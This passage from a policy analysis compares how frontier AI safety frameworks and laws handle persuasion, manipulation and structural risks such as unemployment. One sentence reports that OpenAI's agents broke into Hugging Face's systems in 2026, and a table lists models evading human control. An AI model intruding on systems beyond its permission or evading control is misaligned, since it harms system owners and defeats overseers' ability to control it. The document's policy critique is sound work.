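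The company also concedes that its safeguards protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. By the one-agent test, even misuse is therefore partly structural, because one company's safeguards achieve little while its rivals' models can still be misused.

Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind uses two baselines. It defines its misuse thresholds by the harm a model adds compared with a world without generative AI. But when it decides whether to release a model that has reached a threshold, it may consider rivals' models. It reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. The objection to three companies each reporting no added damage applies here too.

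An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new version an improvement but says that its governance section is thin and that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability. This criticism matters for which risks the framework covers as well as for how it tests them, because the company alone decides whether to add a new domain, such as unemployment.

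Anthropic overhauled its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause. According to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the new version centres on Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports.

All these frameworks could change quickly. OpenAI was already rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. In late July, when that attack had just become public, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* still listed version 3.1 as the latest.

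### How persuasion left OpenAI's framework and came back

In less than two and a half years, OpenAI put persuasion inside its boundary, moved it out and brought it back in. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked it alongside cybersecurity, weapons and autonomous models. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes people a lot of effort, whereas a model could produce it for almost nothing. It graded models by the human work they could match:

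| Level | What the model can produce |
|---|---|
| Low | Content about as persuasive as a low-quality article |
| Medium | Content about as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece |
| High | Content about as persuasive as someone who can change opinion across a whole country |
| Critical | Content that can convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |

Under the rules of the time, OpenAI could release a model only if it scored "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. The company justified the "high" level by citing the danger to elections and democracy, so the framework tracked a structural effect through its effect on individuals. The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as expecting superhuman persuasion "well before" superhuman general intelligence.

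In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. The new framework said this was because persuasion did not fit its criteria and because OpenAI believed that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said that the company would deal with persuasion in other ways, including its rules for how models should behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI researcher Sandhini Agarwal said in Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) that the framework's changes were meant to shift the company's efforts towards safeguards.

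The first reason is about who should act. Schools, broadcasters and election officials may be able to do more about propaganda than a developer can, but they would still benefit from knowing how persuasive the next model is, and the developer can find that out first. OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion failed to meet. Its wording suggests it was the severity criterion, since a stolen election need not kill anyone or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

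Critics thought the decision was badly timed. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune it was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. The 2026 study of champion debaters and canvassers supports his point about persuasiveness.

OpenAI has a better defence than the ones it gave in 2025. The same skill that persuades someone to vote for a dishonest candidate can persuade someone else to stop smoking, so a test of persuasiveness does not separate good uses from bad. The danger often comes from campaigns in which thousands of accounts send coordinated messages, and a company can detect these only by watching how people use the model after release. But monitoring comes too late to affect the decision to release, and it doesn't work for a model that people run on their own computers. Testing before release would at least indicate how much monitoring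 the company needs.

The EU's Code, by contrast, named harmful manipulation as a systemic risk in July 2025. Two months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). The company calls the threshold exploratory. It recommends only moderate security against theft of such a model, partly because manipulation causes harm more slowly than other misuse and society can defend itself.

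Google DeepMind (2026) described how it measures manipulation. Researchers record people's attitudes, then randomly assign them to non-AI material, a model explicitly instructed to steer them, or a model without that instruction. Afterwards they measure attitudes again and observe people's behavior. The method can identify a manipulative model but, like other trials on individuals, it can't show what happens to an election when both sides use one.

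Persuasion returned to OpenAI's documents in May 2026 as "harmful manipulation", the Code's term for it. For the other three risks the Code names, OpenAI estimates the likelihood and severity of harm and sets out three tiers of capability. For manipulation, it calls its approach exploratory, publishes no tiers, and repeats that monitoring after release often works better than testing before it. This appears to conflict with the Code, which lets companies omit tiers only for risks other than these four, although the full version that goes to the EU may include tiers for manipulation.

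OpenAI seems to have included persuasion again because of the law, since its view of how to deal with persuasion has barely changed. Between 2023 and 2026, the company changed its position on whether to include persuasion, although the kind of effect stayed the same.

### Research papers and audits

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind excluded structural risks from their 2025 paper on technical safety. They reasoned that the category is very large, that each risk often needs its own solution, and that a developer can do little about many of them without new norms or institutions. This is sensible for a paper about engineering methods, but it would be a weak reason for a company to leave the same risks out of a release decision. Even if the company can't create the necessary institutions, it can delay release until they exist.

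Brundage and colleagues made a similar choice in their 2026 proposal for independent audits. They did not design their list of risks to cover structural ones, though they do not oppose audits that do. Such audits would need a different method. An inspector can check a company's security or rerun its tests on a model, but a finding about unemployment would require evidence from thousands of other firms.

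Audits can also be limited to a scope that someone else has set. A California State Assembly analysis describes an earlier version of SB 53 that would have required auditors to check, from 2030, whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The final law requires large developers only to describe how they use third parties. Under the earlier version, an auditor could have confirmed that a company followed all of its protocols without learning anything about an effect that those protocols omit.

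The *International AI Safety Report*, by contrast, includes labour market disruption and the loss of human autonomy. It can more easily cover a wide range of risks because describing a risk there doesn't require anyone to stop a release. A company that adds a risk to its framework may have to test for it, build safeguards and answer to a regulator. Documents with legal or commercial consequences therefore tend to be narrower, and a short list in one of them isn't evidence that the missing effects are small.

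### Which effects the rules leave out

The table sets eight effects against five documents. Where a document does not discuss an effect, the entry comes from applying its wording.

| Effect | SB 53 | EU Code | OpenAI, May 2026 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | International AI Safety Report 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with bioweapons | Yes | Named | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Large cyberattack | If the model acts without meaningful human oversight | Named | Yes | Yes | Yes |
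| Model evades human control | Yes | Named | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation of voters | No | Named | Yes, without published tiers | Yes, as an exploratory threshold | Yes |
| Many small frauds with a large total | No | Could qualify | Not named | Not named | Yes |
| Mass unemployment | No | Could qualify, under economic security | No | No threshold | Yes |
| Weakened nuclear deterrence | No | Not named, but could fall under public security | No | No threshold | Not a topic of its own |
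| Gradual loss of human influence | No | Could qualify in part, under concentration of power | No | No threshold | In part, as loss of autonomy |

SB 53 covers none of the last five effects. In the EU, a company that signs the Code must deal with manipulation, but it must deal with the four effects below manipulation only if it finds that they are systemic. The AI Act's binding definition of systemic risk mentions society as a whole, so EU officials could argue that a company should have included unemployment. Until they do, neither set of rules clearly requires a developer to analyse any of those four effects. Other laws, such as those against fraud, cover parts of them but do not require a developer to assess them before releasing a model.

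The people who study these effects mostly can't act on what they find. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can show that young people's employment is falling in jobs exposed to AI, and statistics offices can publish the unemployment rate, but neither can delay a model or attach conditions to its release. The *International AI Safety Report* can't do so either, nor can Kulveit and colleagues, who study the loss of human influence. Defence ministries control their own submarines but not necessarily a company whose model helps a rival find them. Britain's AI Security Institute employs specialists who test the most advanced models, but it has no regulation to enforce, as the experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter point out.

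The EU's AI Office oversees the rules, but when the European Commission published the Code, the same experts warned that the office had too few staff and that they were too busy with urgent deadlines. They wrote that nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier of AI and working out what they meant for the office. They recommended creating a foresight unit to do this and expanding the AI safety unit to 100 people.
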